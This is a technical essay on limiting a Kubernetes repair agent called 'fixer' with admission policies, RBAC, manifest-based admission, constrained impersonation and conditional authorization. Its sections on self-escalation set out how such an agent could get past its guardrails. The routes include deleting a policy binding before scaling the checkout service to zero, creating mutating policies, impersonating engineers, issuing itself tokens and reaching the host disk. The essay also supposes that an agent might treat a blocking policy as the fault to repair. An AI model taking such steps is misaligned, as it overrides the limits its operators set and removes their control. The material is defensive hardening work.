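Before Kubernetes had policies in CEL, administrators who wanted their own admission rules had to run a webhook, a separate service that the API server calls over the network. The API server waits for the webhook's answer before it stores a write. Gatekeeper and Kyverno are ready-made policy engines that normally run as webhooks. Gatekeeper's rules traditionally use Rego, the language of the general-purpose policy engine Open Policy Agent, and Kyverno's policies are Kubernetes objects in YAML.

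| Mechanism | What a rule can use | Delay | If the checker stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValidatingAdmissionPolicy | The request, both versions of the object, the namespace, parameters and permissions | No network call | It runs inside the API server, so it stops only when the server does |
| Custom webhook | Anything its programmer can fetch | A network call and the service's own work | The API server refuses matching writes or admits them unchecked |
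| Gatekeeper | The request and copies of other cluster objects | A network call | As for a custom webhook |
| Kyverno | The request and data it fetches from the cluster | A network call | As for a custom webhook |

Kubernetes' *KEP-3488* (2022), the design proposal for the built-in policies, gives reliability as a main reason for them. When a webhook does not answer, the cluster can either refuse the writes the webhook should have checked (fail closed), which makes the whole cluster less available, or admit them (fail open), which weakens the policy.

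The choice between failing open and failing closed is especially hard with a repair agent, which does most of its work when something is already broken. If the webhook runs on the machines that have failed, a cluster that fails closed rejects the repair. A cluster that fails open leaves the agent with all of its overly broad permissions during the outage, when its logs are full of unusual text and the engineers are busy. A built-in policy avoids this problem because, according to Kubernetes, CEL expressions keep working as long as the API server is available.

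CEL rules also have a limit on their running time. For rules on custom kinds of object, *package cel*, part of Kubernetes' code documentation, gives limits that correspond to roughly 0.1 seconds for one expression and one second for all of an object's rules. Admission policies also have a limit on the computation used to evaluate them, according to pkg.go.dev.

Webhooks remain useful for checks that a built-in policy can't make. The 2022 proposal rules out requests to external systems, probably forever, and leaves checks on objects already in the cluster to separate policy frameworks. A webhook could reject a request to scale up `checkout` while its database is overloaded, or count the agent's writes over the past hour. But its data about other objects may be slightly out of date, so two writes in quick succession could both pass.

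The rules for `fixer` can be checked using only the two versions of the Deployment and an approved template. The shop should therefore use the built-in mechanism for them, and add a webhook only for a rule that depends on outside information. The built-in mechanism will still enforce the replica limits if the webhook fails open.

### Testing the policy

An administrator can test a policy on a live cluster without changing anything. In a server-side dry run, the API server performs authorization and admission as usual but does not store the result. This command tests the second of the shop's four original requests in the agent's name:

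```bash
kubectl scale deployment checkout -n shop --replicas=0 \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:ops:fixer --dry-run=server
```

The administrator needs permission to impersonate `fixer`. Without `--as`, the request would come from the administrator and the match condition would skip the policy, so the rule would seem to have failed. The option `--dry-run=client` does not test the rule, because the request never reaches the admission stage.

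Dry runs cover only the requests that somebody thinks to test. To test the policy on real traffic, the shop can first bind it with `validationActions: [Audit]`, which makes the API server admit violations and record them in the audit log. If a legitimate repair is among them, the administrator can correct the policy before switching to `Deny`. The policy doesn't block any writes until then, so the shop should leave `checkout-patch` unbound until the switch.

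A third action, `Warn`, warns the client of the violation. This is a weak control for a language-model agent, because the write has already gone through and the model may ignore the warning. A refusal message also returns to the agent, and its wording can influence what the agent tries next. "Ask the engineer on call to scale below 2 replicas" would be more useful than just stating the limit.

The shop can keep the following requests as a test suite. All but the last come from `fixer`, and `checkout` starts with 6 replicas unless the table lists another number.

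| Request | Route | Expected result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 replicas | `deployments/scale` | Accepted | Within both limits |
| 12 replicas | `deployments/scale` | Accepted | Exactly double |
| 13 replicas | `deployments/scale` | Refused | More than double |
| 2 replicas | `deployments/scale` | Refused | Less than half |
| 0 replicas | `deployments/scale` | Refused | Policy treats the missing count as zero |
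| 0 replicas | `deployments` | Refused | Below the minimum |
| 40 replicas | `deployments` | Refused | Above the maximum |
| Approved template, starting from 30 replicas | `deployments` | Accepted | Count unchanged, template matches |
| Approved image with one new environment variable | `deployments` | Refused | Template does not match |
| Owner reference to an object that does not exist | `deployments` | Refused | Metadata changed |
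| Delete `checkout` | `deployments` | Refused with 403 | No role allows it |
| 0 replicas, sent by an engineer | `deployments/scale` | Accepted | Policy applies only to `fixer` |

The approved template needs particular attention because Kubernetes adds default values to templates when it stores them. If the defaults in the PodTemplate differ from those in the Deployment, the policy will reject the repair that the shop wants to allow. The suite should include both requests for zero, because a rule can catch one and miss the other. The shop should rerun the whole suite after every Kubernetes upgrade, since a new version can add fields or permit values that earlier versions rejected.

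## Stopping an agent from widening its own permissions

The policies that limit `fixer` are objects in the cluster, and so are the roles that give it permissions. Suppose that during a bad outage an engineer binds `fixer` to `cluster-admin`, the built-in role that allows everything. The replica limits still apply, because the API server runs admission checks whatever role the client has. But the agent can now get around them with two requests:

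```text
DELETE /apis/admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1/validatingadmissionpolicybindings/fixer-replicas

PATCH /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/shop/deployments/checkout/scale
{"spec": {"replicas": 0}}
```

The first request deletes the binding, which turns the policy off, and the second takes the payment page offline. This can happen without an attacker, because a language-model agent that gets an error message from `fixer-replicas` may decide that the policy is the fault it should repair.

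### Why stored policies cannot protect themselves

Another ValidatingAdmissionPolicy would not prevent the deletion. The API server never applies policies or webhooks stored in the API to the objects that configure admission: validating and mutating policies, their bindings, and the two kinds of webhook configuration. Kubernetes gives the risk of a lockout as the reason. If a policy mistakenly refused every update and deletion, including its own, nobody could correct it through the API.

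Authorization does apply to these objects, so the usual defence is to give agents no right to change them. This works until somebody grants an agent a broad role that includes that right, because RBAC has no rule that could take it away. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, a design proposal from January 2026, considered adding deny rules to RBAC but rejected the idea because it would require a major redesign and would not solve a second problem, which arises when a cluster starts.

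A new API server can start serving requests before anyone has created its policies. The same gap appears, and can last a long time, when administrators restore a cluster from a backup or recover from an etcd failure. A repair agent is likely to be busy then. If the restore recreates the RoleBinding for `checkout-patch` before the policy `fixer-release`, the agent can edit the whole Pod template until the policy is back.

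### Policies in files

Kubernetes v1.36 introduced manifest-based admission control in April 2026 to close both gaps. An administrator stores policies as files on the machine that runs the API server and enters their directory in the `staticManifestsDir` field of a configuration file that the server reads at startup.

The Kubernetes API server loads manifest-based admission policies from files before it accepts requests. These policies are not API objects, so no API request can change or delete them, and they keep working when etcd is unavailable. According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, the server evaluates them before the policies stored in the API, and they can also apply to the objects that configure admission. If a mistaken rule causes a lockout, an administrator can end it by correcting the file.

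The documentation includes a policy that protects other policies if they carry a certain label. With a label of the shop's own, its central part looks like this:

```yaml
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["admissionregistration.k8s.io"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
      resources:
      - "validatingadmissionpolicies"
      - "mutatingadmissionpolicies"
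      - "validatingadmissionpolicybindings"
      - "mutatingadmissionpolicybindings"
      - "validatingwebhookconfigurations"
      - "mutatingwebhookconfigurations"
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      !has(oldObject.metadata.labels) ||
      !('shop.example/protected' in oldObject.metadata.labels) ||
      oldObject.metadata.labels['shop.example/protected'] != 'true'
```

The expression rejects any write to a stored object that has this label set to `true` and accepts writes to any other stored object. A shorter version in the Kubernetes announcement omits mutating policies and their bindings, so the label would not protect them.

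The table shows what the rule would do if `fixer` had `cluster-admin` and the shop had labelled its policies and bindings.

| Request from `fixer` | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the binding `fixer-replicas` | Refused | The stored object has the label |
| Remove the label, to delete the binding afterwards | Refused | Removing the label is an update to a labelled object |
| Delete a policy that nobody labelled | Accepted | The rule covers only labelled objects |
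| Change the approved PodTemplate | Accepted | It is a parameter, not an admission object |
| Create a new mutating policy | Accepted | The rule does not cover creation |

The last row matters because a mutating policy changes other people's writes. The agent could create one that sets the replica count to zero whenever an engineer updates `checkout`. `fixer-replicas` would skip that write because it comes from the engineer. A separate file-based policy that forbids agents from creating these objects is a simpler and better fix than adding `CREATE` to the list of operations. With `CREATE` in the list, the expression would produce an error because a create request has no old object, and the failure policy `Fail` would make the server refuse new policies from everyone.

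The label also stops the program that normally deploys the shop's policies. To change a labelled policy, the shop has to edit the file first, or exempt that program by name. If it exempts the program, anyone who steals the program's credentials can remove the limits.

### What the files cannot do, and who can change them

Policies in files cannot refer to anything stored in the API. They take no parameters, their bindings can name only policies from the same set of files, and webhooks need a fixed URL. The shop could move `fixer-replicas` and its binding into a file if it adds the required ending `.static.k8s.io` to their names. `fixer-release` has to stay in the API because it reads the approved PodTemplate, so the shop can protect it only with the label.

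Large clusters run several API servers. Each loads its own files, and Kubernetes does not synchronise them. If one server lacks the file that blocks a request, an agent that repeats the request may reach that server and succeed. Administrators can detect differences by comparing the configuration hashes that the servers publish.

A running server picks up changes to the files without a restart. If a new version is invalid, the server keeps the old one and logs an error, so a stricter rule with a typo doesn't take effect. An invalid file also prevents the server from starting, so an administrator who overlooks the logged error may not discover the mistake until the next restart.

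The protection depends on who can write to the disk, which includes anyone with administrator access to the machine and anyone who can change what a configuration tool such as Ansible or Puppet installs there. The Kubernetes project also suggests distributing the files through mounted ConfigMaps. A ConfigMap is itself an API object, so the original problem would return if an agent could edit it.

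An agent may also be able to reach the disk from inside the cluster. The Kubernetes documentation warns that a client with permission to create PersistentVolumes can give a Pod access to the file system of the machine it runs on. If that machine also runs the API server, the Pod could overwrite the policies. Another example policy in the documentation forbids privileged containers, but it checks only the `privileged` field and would not detect such a volume.

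Kubernetes promoted the feature to beta in v1.37. The design proposal calls for the feature to be on by default in beta, but it has no effect until an administrator supplies files. Customers of managed Kubernetes services usually can't edit the API server's disk, so they depend on their provider to offer the feature.

### The check on roles and bindings

An agent can also widen its permissions by editing a role or binding itself to a stronger one. According to Kubernetes, its API server checks for this even if the cluster doesn't use RBAC for authorization. A client can create or change a role only if it already has every permission in that role, in the same namespace or cluster-wide. To create a binding, it must already have every permission in the role the binding assigns.

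Suppose `fixer` has the `checkout-patch` role and may also write roles and bindings in `shop`. If `fixer` tries to add `delete` to `checkout-patch`, the server rejects the change because `fixer` cannot delete Deployments. The server also rejects the change if `fixer` tries to bind itself to `edit`.

The verbs `escalate` and `bind` lift the check. A client with `escalate` on roles can write any permission into a role, and a client with `bind` on a role can assign that role without having its permissions. Both verbs are dangerous to give an agent, but `bind` is useful if an administrator limits it to named roles. For example, the shop could have a small conventional program that gives `fixer` the role `checkout-patch` during an outage and removes it afterwards. With `bind` on that role alone, the program could assign the role but not patch a Deployment itself. RBAC does not restrict who receives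 the role, so the shop would also need a field rule on RoleBindings that accepts only `fixer`.

The check compares only resource-level permissions, so it is weaker where an administrator has granted too much. Because `fixer` holds all of `checkout-patch`, the check would let it bind that role to another service account, `helper`. If `fixer` could also get a token for `helper`, it could patch the Deployment without the field rules, which apply only to the name `fixer`. An agent whose limits depend on field rules should therefore not be allowed to create bindings. The shop could also reverse the match condition so that the rules apply to all service accounts except those it exempts.

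The check covers only roles and their bindings. A client allowed to create a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can apply it to objects the client has no permission to access. Such a policy can't grant the agent permissions, but it can block an engineer's repair. Deleting a policy is worse, because the agent regains whatever the policy had blocked, and no check determines whether the agent should be able to do those things.

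Several other permissions let a client get around the check by acting under another name or changing which rules apply. The table is based on a list of escalation risks from Kubernetes.

| Permission | What an agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| `impersonate` on users | Send requests in an engineer's name |
| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | Issue itself a token for another service account |
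| Create and approve certificate requests for API clients | Get a certificate in any name, including that of a Kubernetes component |
| `patch` on namespaces | Change labels that determine which security rules apply there |
| Control of mutating webhooks | Alter what other clients write |

`cluster-admin` includes all of these. In the outage at the start of this section, `fixer` could have impersonated an engineer and scaled `checkout` to zero without touching `fixer-replicas`. Protecting the policies from deletion therefore does not make it safe to give an agent `cluster-admin`.

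### One identity per agent

Both layers identify the agent by its username, so if two agents share a service account, each has the permissions of both, and neither a field rule nor the audit log can distinguish between them. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* explains how agents can come to share an account by accident: a Pod that names no service account runs as its namespace's `default` account. Each agent should have its own service account.

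Kubernetes normally places the service account's token in a file inside the Pod, where an agent with a shell can read it. An administrator can prevent this by setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false`. This makes sense for the model's Pod if the tools that call the API run in a separate Pod, since only the tools need the token.

According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, these tokens last one hour by default, and the kubelet replaces them before they expire. But the security company Tenable warns in a hardening guide that Kubernetes by default extends their lifetime to one year, to help older programs that don't reload their tokens. A sample token in the Kubernetes documentation has a `warnafter` time stamp about an hour (3,607 seconds) after issue but expires after 365 days. If someone copies such a token from an agent's Pod, it may work for as long as the Pod exists, up to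 a year. Setting the API server's `--service-account-extend-token-expiration` parameter to `false` turns off the extension, so the tokens expire after one hour by default.

An administrator who wants to stop a misbehaving agent cannot revoke a single short-lived token, because Kubernetes keeps no record of the tokens it issues. The alternatives have different effects:

| Action | What it stops | What remains |
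|---|---|---|
| Delete the agent's RoleBinding | The permissions from that binding | The agent's identity and its other bindings |
| Delete the agent's Pod | Tokens bound to that Pod | A controller may start a new Pod with a new token |
| Delete and recreate the service account | All tokens for the account | Existing bindings, which apply to the new account of the same name |
| Delete a Secret that holds a long-lived token | That token | The account's other tokens |

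Deleting the Pod may not end the agent's access immediately. The API server can accept the Pod's token until 60 seconds after its deletion timestamp, which already includes the Pod's shutdown grace period. If a Deployment runs the agent, the administrator should scale the Deployment to zero first, or it will soon start a replacement Pod. Services outside the cluster that verify tokens without calling the API server will accept a token until it expires.

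None of the agents should belong to the group `system:masters`. Its members bypass RBAC entirely, so deleting their bindings takes nothing away.

### Acting for a person

An agent that carries out people's requests becomes a confused deputy if it uses its own permissions for everyone. For each request, it should be able to take an action only if the user may take that action and the agent may take it on a user's behalf.

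Ordinary Kubernetes impersonation enforces only the impersonated user's permissions. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* describes it as all or nothing, so a client that may impersonate Jane can do everything Jane can do, in every namespace. If Jane is an administrator, an attacker who controls an agent that can impersonate her gets administrator access too.

Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025) proposed constrained impersonation, which adds the second set. It was an alpha feature in v1.35 and has been on by default, as a beta, since v1.36. An administrator writes one rule for whom the agent may act as and another for what it may do in that role:

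```yaml
# In a ClusterRole: fixer may act as Jane
- apiGroups: ["authentication.k8s.io"]
  resources: ["users"]
  resourceNames: ["jane@shop.example"]
  verbs: ["impersonate:user-info"]

# In a Role in the namespace shop: what it may do as a user
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["impersonate-on:user-info:patch"]
```

When `fixer` tries to patch the `checkout` Deployment in Jane's name, the API server checks both rules and then checks whether Jane may patch it. A request from `fixer` to delete the Deployment in her name fails even if Jane may delete it.

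The designers considered a literal intersection, in which both Jane and the agent would need the ordinary `patch` permission. They rejected it because it would give the agent a permission it should not have, which would let `fixer` patch Deployments without acting for anyone. Under constrained impersonation, `fixer` can patch them only while impersonating a user.

The same feature helps with programs that run on every machine. Kubernetes describes reporters that update node status. These used to need permission to update every node in the cluster, so an attacker on one machine could mark all the others as not ready. Kubernetes' *Secure Status Reporting* explains that a reporter can now impersonate only the node it runs on. The API server verifies this using the node name attached to the reporter's token.

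Constrained impersonation has weaknesses for an agent like `fixer`. If the new checks fail, the server falls back to the old `impersonate` verb, so an administrator has to remove any old grant for the new limits to have an effect. The rule for which users `fixer` may impersonate is also separate from the rule for what it may do as them. If `fixer` may impersonate Jane and Omar, and may patch Deployments and create Secrets while impersonating a user, an administrator can't restrict it to patching Deployments as Jane and creating Secrets as Omar. The damage is limited because the impersonated user must also have permission for the action.

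The third weakness is that the field rules in `fixer-replicas` do not apply, because admission runs under Jane's name. The proposal explicitly excludes passing the agent's identity to later stages. The audit log records both names, but only after the decision. The shop could let `fixer` make its own repairs under its own name, subject to the field rules, and use impersonation only for requests from people. Jane could then ask it to scale `checkout` to zero, which she can do herself.

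The API server also can't verify that Jane asked for anything, so an attacker who controls `fixer` can act as any user on its list. Token exchange, a standard extension of OAuth, reduces this risk. The agent sends a token it received from Jane to an identity service, which issues a new token that has a narrower scope and can name both Jane and the agent. The agent can't get this new token without a valid one from Jane. However, RBAC checks only users and groups, so the narrower scope has no effect in Kubernetes unless the administrator translates it into a user or group.

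### A strict subset of the user's permissions

Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, proposes a stronger rule. Despite its name, the system controls which company documents and actions agents can reach, not what they write to a cluster. If P_u is the set of a user's permissions and P_a that of the user's agent, the rule is:

```text
P_a ⊂ P_u     and     T(o, a) ≥ T(o, u)  for every operation o that both may perform
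```

The agent's permissions must be a strict subset of its user's, so the user can do at least one thing that the agent cannot. T is the level of approval an operation needs. At the lowest level, the agent acts alone. At the next, the user confirms in the agent's interface. At the highest, the user confirms through a separate channel that the agent can neither read nor write. The agent must always need at least as much approval as its user.

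The prototype enforces the rule when an administrator registers an agent. In tests, it rejected agents whose permissions equaled or exceeded their user's, and agents with a lower approval level. Mouzouni wrote a formal specification of the rule but had not yet run the program that would check it. A separate formal check of other properties, such as never delivering expired documents, found no violations across 4.6 million states of the system.

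Mouzouni also compared the system with RBAC in five attack scenarios on invented company data. The full system blocked all five attacks and RBAC blocked four. RBAC let an agent email confidential prices because the agent had its user's role, which allowed sending email. The full system blocked this attack by requiring approval for any external email from the agent, not by detecting the prices. The result is weak evidence against RBAC, since giving the agent a separate role without email would have blocked the attack too.

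A check at registration can also go out of date. If Jane loses a permission a week later, her agent may keep it unless the system compares their permissions again. The design includes a step that passes permission changes to active sessions. Constrained impersonation avoids the problem because the API server checks Jane's current permissions for each request.

The strict-subset rule is a sensible minimum but easy to satisfy, since an agent that lacks a single trivial permission passes. A more useful rule would list the permissions every agent must lack. In a Kubernetes cluster, these should include permission to write roles, bindings or admission policies, to issue tokens for other accounts, and to impersonate other identities without restriction.

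## Conditional authorization: one rule for both layers

The shop limits `fixer` with roles and bindings in RBAC and with policies and policy bindings in admission control, but no single object contains the whole limit. In *KEP-5681*, Käldström, an engineer at Upbound, proposes a way to write such a limit as one rule that takes effect partly at authorization and partly at admission. Micah Hausler of AWS, who co-chairs SIG Auth, the Kubernetes group responsible for access control, contributed to the proposal.

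### The case against over-granting

An administrator who grants an agent too broad a permission and then limits it with an admission policy has to identify the agent twice. The RoleBinding for `checkout-patch` lists the service account `fixer`, and the match condition in the admission policy repeats its full username. If the two differ, as in the `agent-guardrails` example, the agent gets the permission without the limit. If one rule contained both the permission and the limit, misidentifying the agent would withhold the permission, and someone would notice.

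The admission policy has to be active before the administrator creates the RoleBinding, and the administrator has to delete the RoleBinding before the policy. A deployment tool that applies the files in another order leaves the agent without the policy's limits for a while.

Users cannot see an admission rule in advance. If `fixer` asks the API server whether it may patch `checkout`, the answer is yes, although `fixer-release` rejects almost every possible patch. A language-model agent that checks its permissions before planning a repair is therefore misled and discovers the limit only when a write fails.

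The most serious objection is that Kubernetes does not check whether the person who writes a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy has any rights over the objects it covers. Anyone who can put such a policy into effect can write a rule that is always false, apply it to every operation on every resource, and block all writes to the cluster until an administrator removes it. Käldström concludes that administrators should not give this permission to people who manage a single namespace, even though those managers may have good reasons to limit an agent in their namespace.

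A company that supplies an external authorizer cannot offer its customers a rule such as "may create volumes, but only of class `dev`", because it does not control which admission rules each cluster runs. If the check needs an admission webhook, the API server may also have to call that webhook for every write, including writes by people the rule does not apply to.

An administrator can manage the first two problems by keeping the role and the policy in one tested file. The others remain however careful the administrator is, because they result from how Kubernetes divides the work between the layers.

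### Filling in what is already known

A rule that covers both layers depends on values the API server does not have at authorization. Partial evaluation computes an expression as far as the available values allow and keeps the remainder, which Käldström calls the residual.

His example concerns PersistentVolumeClaims, the objects through which applications request storage. The field `storageClassName` selects the type of storage. Two rules each allow a request if their whole expression is true:

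```text
Rule 1:  request.apiGroup == ""
         && request.userInfo.username == "bob"

Rule 2:  request.verb == "create"
         && request.resource == "persistentvolumeclaims"
         && request.apiGroup == ""
         && request.userInfo.username == "alice"
         && object.spec.storageClassName == "dev"
```

At authorization, the server has every value that begins with `request` but not the object. Suppose Alice, Bob and Eve each try to create a claim. After the authorizer fills in the available values, the rules look like this:

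```text
Alice  Rule 1:  true && false                         →  false
       Rule 2:  true && true && true && true
                && object.spec.storageClassName == "dev"
                                  →  object.spec.storageClassName == "dev"
```

Bob    Rule 1:  true && true                          →  true
       Rule 2:  true && true && true && false && ...  →  false

Eve    Rule 1:  true && false                         →  false
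       Rule 2:  true && true && true && false && ...  →  false
```

Bob's request is allowed immediately, and he can choose any storage class. Neither rule can allow Eve's request, whatever her claim contains, so unless another authorizer allows it, the server refuses it without decoding the body. This still protects the server from clients that send huge requests they have no right to make. Only the decision on Alice's request depends on the object, and the residual of Rule 2 becomes a condition on her request.

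If Alice also had a rule allowing her to create any claim, the authorizer would return an unconditional yes and discard the residual, which could no longer affect the outcome. The proposal permits a conditional answer only when the authorizer cannot give a definite one.

The authorizer also substitutes known values into the residual. For example, a rule might require a new object to have the same name as the user who creates it. For a user called `lucas`, the authorizer replaces `request.userInfo.username` with the text `"lucas"`, so the remaining condition depends only on the object.

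Errors make the simplification harder. An evaluator can always reduce `false && x` to false, but in a language that evaluates from left to right, `x && false` produces an error if `x` does. An authorizer can drop `x && false` from a rule that allows requests, because neither result would allow a request. It has to keep it in a rule that denies requests, because an error there can cause a refusal.

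### From authorization to admission

Written as a single rule in the same notation, the shop's range for the replica count would be:

```text
request.userInfo.username == "system:serviceaccount:ops:fixer"
&& request.verb == "patch"
&& request.apiGroup == "apps"
&& request.resource == "deployments"
&& request.subresource == "scale"
&& request.namespace == "shop"
&& request.name == "checkout"
&& object.spec.replicas >= 2 && object.spec.replicas <= 20
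```

A draft of Kubernetes' documentation for v1.37 follows one request through the design. Applied to a request by `fixer` for 8 replicas, the steps are:

1. The API server sends the authorizer a SubjectAccessReview, the standard Kubernetes message for asking whether someone may do something. It contains the username, the verb and the target, but no replica count.
2. The authorizer evaluates all but the last line and returns that line as a condition. The response marks the request as neither allowed nor denied.
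3. Because the request could still succeed, the server stores the condition with it, decodes the body and runs the mutating modules.
4. A new built-in module, AuthorizationConditionsEnforcer, runs before all other validating modules and has the condition evaluated against the final object. The server can evaluate CEL conditions itself. For any other language, it sends the condition and the object back to the authorizer.
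5. The count of 8 satisfies the condition, so the remaining validating modules run and the server stores the change.

In the draft format, the condition from step 2 looks like this:

```yaml
- id: checkout-replicas
  effect: Allow
  condition: "object.spec.replicas >= 2 && object.spec.replicas <= 20"
  description: "fixer must keep between 2 and 20 replicas"
```

If `fixer` asks for 40 replicas and no other authorizer allows the request, the server returns status code 403 with the description in the error message.

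According to the proposal, the API server will not start if an administrator turns on conditional authorization but disables the module that enforces the conditions. The Node authorizer has no such safeguard and runs without an error even if nobody has enabled NodeRestriction.

A client can also see the conditions in advance by sending the API server a SelfSubjectAccessReview, a query about its own permissions. `fixer` could then learn that it may set between 2 and 20 replicas before choosing a number, and so could an attacker who controlled the agent. Käldström accepts this because a rule that works only while it is secret is weak anyway, and because an authorizer can return conditions in a form that users cannot read.

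### Deny, no opinion and allow

Each condition has an effect, which determines what happens if the condition is true. An authorizer may return several conditions as a set. The evaluator goes through the following cases in order and stops at the first that applies:

| Case | Decision |
|---|---|
| A Deny condition is true | Deny |
| A Deny condition produces an error | The authorizer's failure mode determines whether this counts as Deny or no opinion |
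| A NoOpinion condition is true or produces an error | No opinion |
| An Allow condition is true | Allow |
| Anything else, including errors in Allow conditions | No opinion |

A Deny decision ends the request. After "no opinion", the server tries the next authorizer, and refuses the request if none allows it. The NoOpinion effect is useful for a requirement that several Allow conditions share. For example, an authorizer could return one NoOpinion condition that is true outside the platform team's namespaces. When true, it would cancel all of this authorizer's Allow conditions, but other authorizers could still allow the request.

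Suppose the shop's authorizer splits the range for `fixer` into two conditions:

```text
minimum   Deny    object.spec.replicas < 2
maximum   Allow   object.spec.replicas <= 20
```

| Replicas requested | `minimum` (Deny) | `maximum` (Allow) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | False | True | Allow |
| 1 | True | Not needed | Deny |
| 40 | False | False | No opinion |
| 0 | Error | Not needed | Deny or no opinion, depending on the failure mode |

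In the last row, the comparison produces an error because the Scale object omits its zero count, the same gap that probably defeats `agent-guardrails`. The shop should set the failure mode to Deny here. The single Allow condition in the previous example would produce the same error, but the evaluator would ignore it and return "no opinion". An error in an Allow condition can therefore withhold a permission but never grant one, so Allow conditions are safer for most limits.

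During migration, a request for 40 replicas could succeed if `fixer` still has the role `checkout-scale`, because the server checks RBAC next and RBAC allows the request. To prevent this, the shop would have to first delete that role's binding or add a Deny condition for counts above 20. The Deny condition works only if its authorizer comes before RBAC, because the server stops checking authorizers once one allows the request unconditionally.

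If a set of conditions contains an Allow condition, the request may succeed, so the server proceeds to admission and queries the remaining authorizers only if the set evaluates to "no opinion". A set with only Deny or NoOpinion conditions cannot allow the request, so the server queries the other authorizers immediately and rejects the request during authorization if none of them could allow it.

Unlike RBAC, conditional authorization would let an external authorizer at the front of the chain refuse any attempt by `fixer` to scale `checkout` below 2, whatever roles the agent later receives. Even with `cluster-admin`, the agent could not delete the rule if the authorizer stored it outside the Kubernetes API. But it could still impersonate an engineer, so the rule would not make `cluster-admin` safe.

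### Why the conditions travel with the request

Käldström wants an authorizer to evaluate each request against a single version of its rules, a property he calls atomicity. This is his main reason for rejecting a simpler design in which the authorizer evaluates all its rules again at admission, when the whole object is available. The rules may change between the two evaluations.

The current combination of role and admission policy does not guarantee this. Suppose the shop decides that `fixer` should no longer scale anything. The administrator deletes the RoleBinding at noon and, in the correct order, deletes the admission policy a second later. A request to set a replica count to zero passed authorization just before noon and waits two seconds for a slow mutating webhook. By the time it reaches validation, the policy is gone, so the server stores the zero even though no version of the rules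 permitted it. If the condition had been attached to the request at authorization, the server would have refused the write.

A complete second evaluation would also catch this request, because the new rules no longer give `fixer` any permission. But the decision would still combine two versions of the rules, since the old ones would determine which requests reached admission and the new ones would determine the result. It would also usually be slower. With n policies that each take at most time k, a complete evaluation takes up to n × k at each stage, while a typical request with attached conditions needs only about k at the second.

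Käldström also considered having the authorizer store the conditions under an identifier for each request. The authorizer would then have to keep state between requests, and a company running several copies would have to route each follow-up query to the copy that stored the conditions. The authorizer also could not determine how long to keep the conditions, because the API server may reuse a cached response for later requests.

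In the proposal, the two stages have these forms:

```text
authorize : metadata × policies   → Allow, Deny, NoOpinion or a set of conditions
evaluate  : conditions × new object × old object × request options
                                  → Allow, Deny or NoOpinion
```

The second function has no access to the policies, so a change to them cannot affect a request that has already passed the first. The first function still gives the same answer for the same metadata and policies, which lets the server cache the conditions. If the cached conditions are in CEL, the server can decide a write without calling the authorizer.

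The cache could also delay rule changes, because the API server would keep conditions for as long as it keeps plain answers. If the shop lowered the maximum from 20 replicas to 10, `fixer` might still be able to set 20 for the next five minutes. Each decision would follow a single version of the rules, but possibly an old one. An administrator can shorten the cache time, but the API server would then call the authorizer more often.

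Under the proposal, only the authorizer that wrote a set of conditions or the API server's built-in evaluator may evaluate it. An earlier idea was to send the conditions to ordinary admission webhooks, which would report the result. A user with permission to register webhooks could then have added one that approved everything.

### Cedar and rules that software can compare

*KEP-5681* does not prescribe a policy language. The prototype uses Cedar, an open-source authorization language that AWS donated to the foundation behind Kubernetes. Upbound's *kubernetes-cedar-authorizer* partially evaluates Cedar policies, and its developers intend to merge it into Cedar Access Control for Kubernetes if the experiment succeeds. Käldström developed the design in his master's thesis at Aalto University.

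*Conditional Authorization for Kubernetes, SIG Auth presentation* (Käldström, 2025) describes a prototype in which a single Cedar policy replaces the role, the binding and the admission policy. The prototype uses the API server's descriptions of its objects to produce a schema, a list of fields and their types. An editor can then mark a mistake such as `object.replicas` while the author is writing the policy. The types also make partial evaluation more reliable. If the schema shows that a field exists and holds a number, the evaluator can rule out some of the errors that would otherwise prevent it from simplifying an expression.

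A typed rule must also account for API versions, because a field called `spec.foo` in version 1 may be `spec.bar` in version 2. Käldström suggests that a rule name the versions it covers. If Kubernetes later adds version 3, writes in that version fail until the rule's author extends it. An ordinary list of forbidden values, by contrast, does not restrict a new field.

Cedar's other advantage is that software can translate its policies into logical formulas and give them to an SMT solver. This is a program that looks for values that make a formula true, or proves that none exist. According to Käldström (2025), in *Conditional Authorization, SIG Auth Deep Dive*, a solver can show that two versions of a policy are equivalent, that a rule can never apply, or that a new policy grants more than its author has. The last check compares two sets of permissions:

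```text
for every request r:   new(r) ⇒ own(r)

which holds exactly if no request r satisfies   new(r) ∧ ¬own(r)
```

Suppose a team leader may scale `checkout` to between 2 and 20 replicas and writes a rule that lets `fixer` scale it to between 2 and 30. The solver finds a counterexample, such as 21, and the authorizer rejects the rule. If the rule stops at 10, no counterexample exists and the authorizer can accept it. Administrators could then let team leaders limit their own agents without giving the leaders power over the whole cluster.

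Such a check would also stop `fixer` from passing on its permissions without the field rules, which it could otherwise do by binding `checkout-patch` to the account `helper`. But Käldström lists the existing check on roles among the parts of Kubernetes that would not support conditions, so an authorizer would have to provide its own check.

Solvers can guarantee an answer only for a restricted language. Käldström therefore excludes loops and quantifiers, such as "for all" and "there exists". The shop's registry rule falls outside this language because it uses `all` to check every container in a Deployment. He acknowledges that important settings are sometimes deep inside an object, and suggests that API designers add a simple top-level field to control the privileged behaviour. A Deployment has no such field for its images. The shop could still write the condition in full CEL, but would lose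 the guaranteed analysis.

A second obstacle for `fixer-release` is that it compares the Deployment with an approved PodTemplate. Käldström left open whether conditions should take parameters, as admission policies can. An authorizer could copy the approved template into the condition, but the proposal limits a condition to 1,024 bytes, and many Pod templates are longer. The shop could therefore move its replica limits into conditional authorization fairly easily, but would probably keep `fixer-release` as an admission policy.

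### Reads, impersonation and the need for an external authorizer

The first version of the proposal covers only requests that pass through admission: writes, deletions, and connections such as running a command in a container. If an authorizer attaches a condition to a list request, the API server rejects it. An administrator therefore still could not limit an agent to reading the Secrets that hold web certificates.

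Käldström sketches an extension that uses selectors, the filters that Kubernetes already passes to authorizers. The server would allow a list request only if every object the selector could match satisfies the conditions. In his example, a user may read objects that belong to `team-1` or `team-2` outside production, and any object in the `test` environment:

```text
(env != "prod" && owner in ["team-1", "team-2"]) || env == "test"
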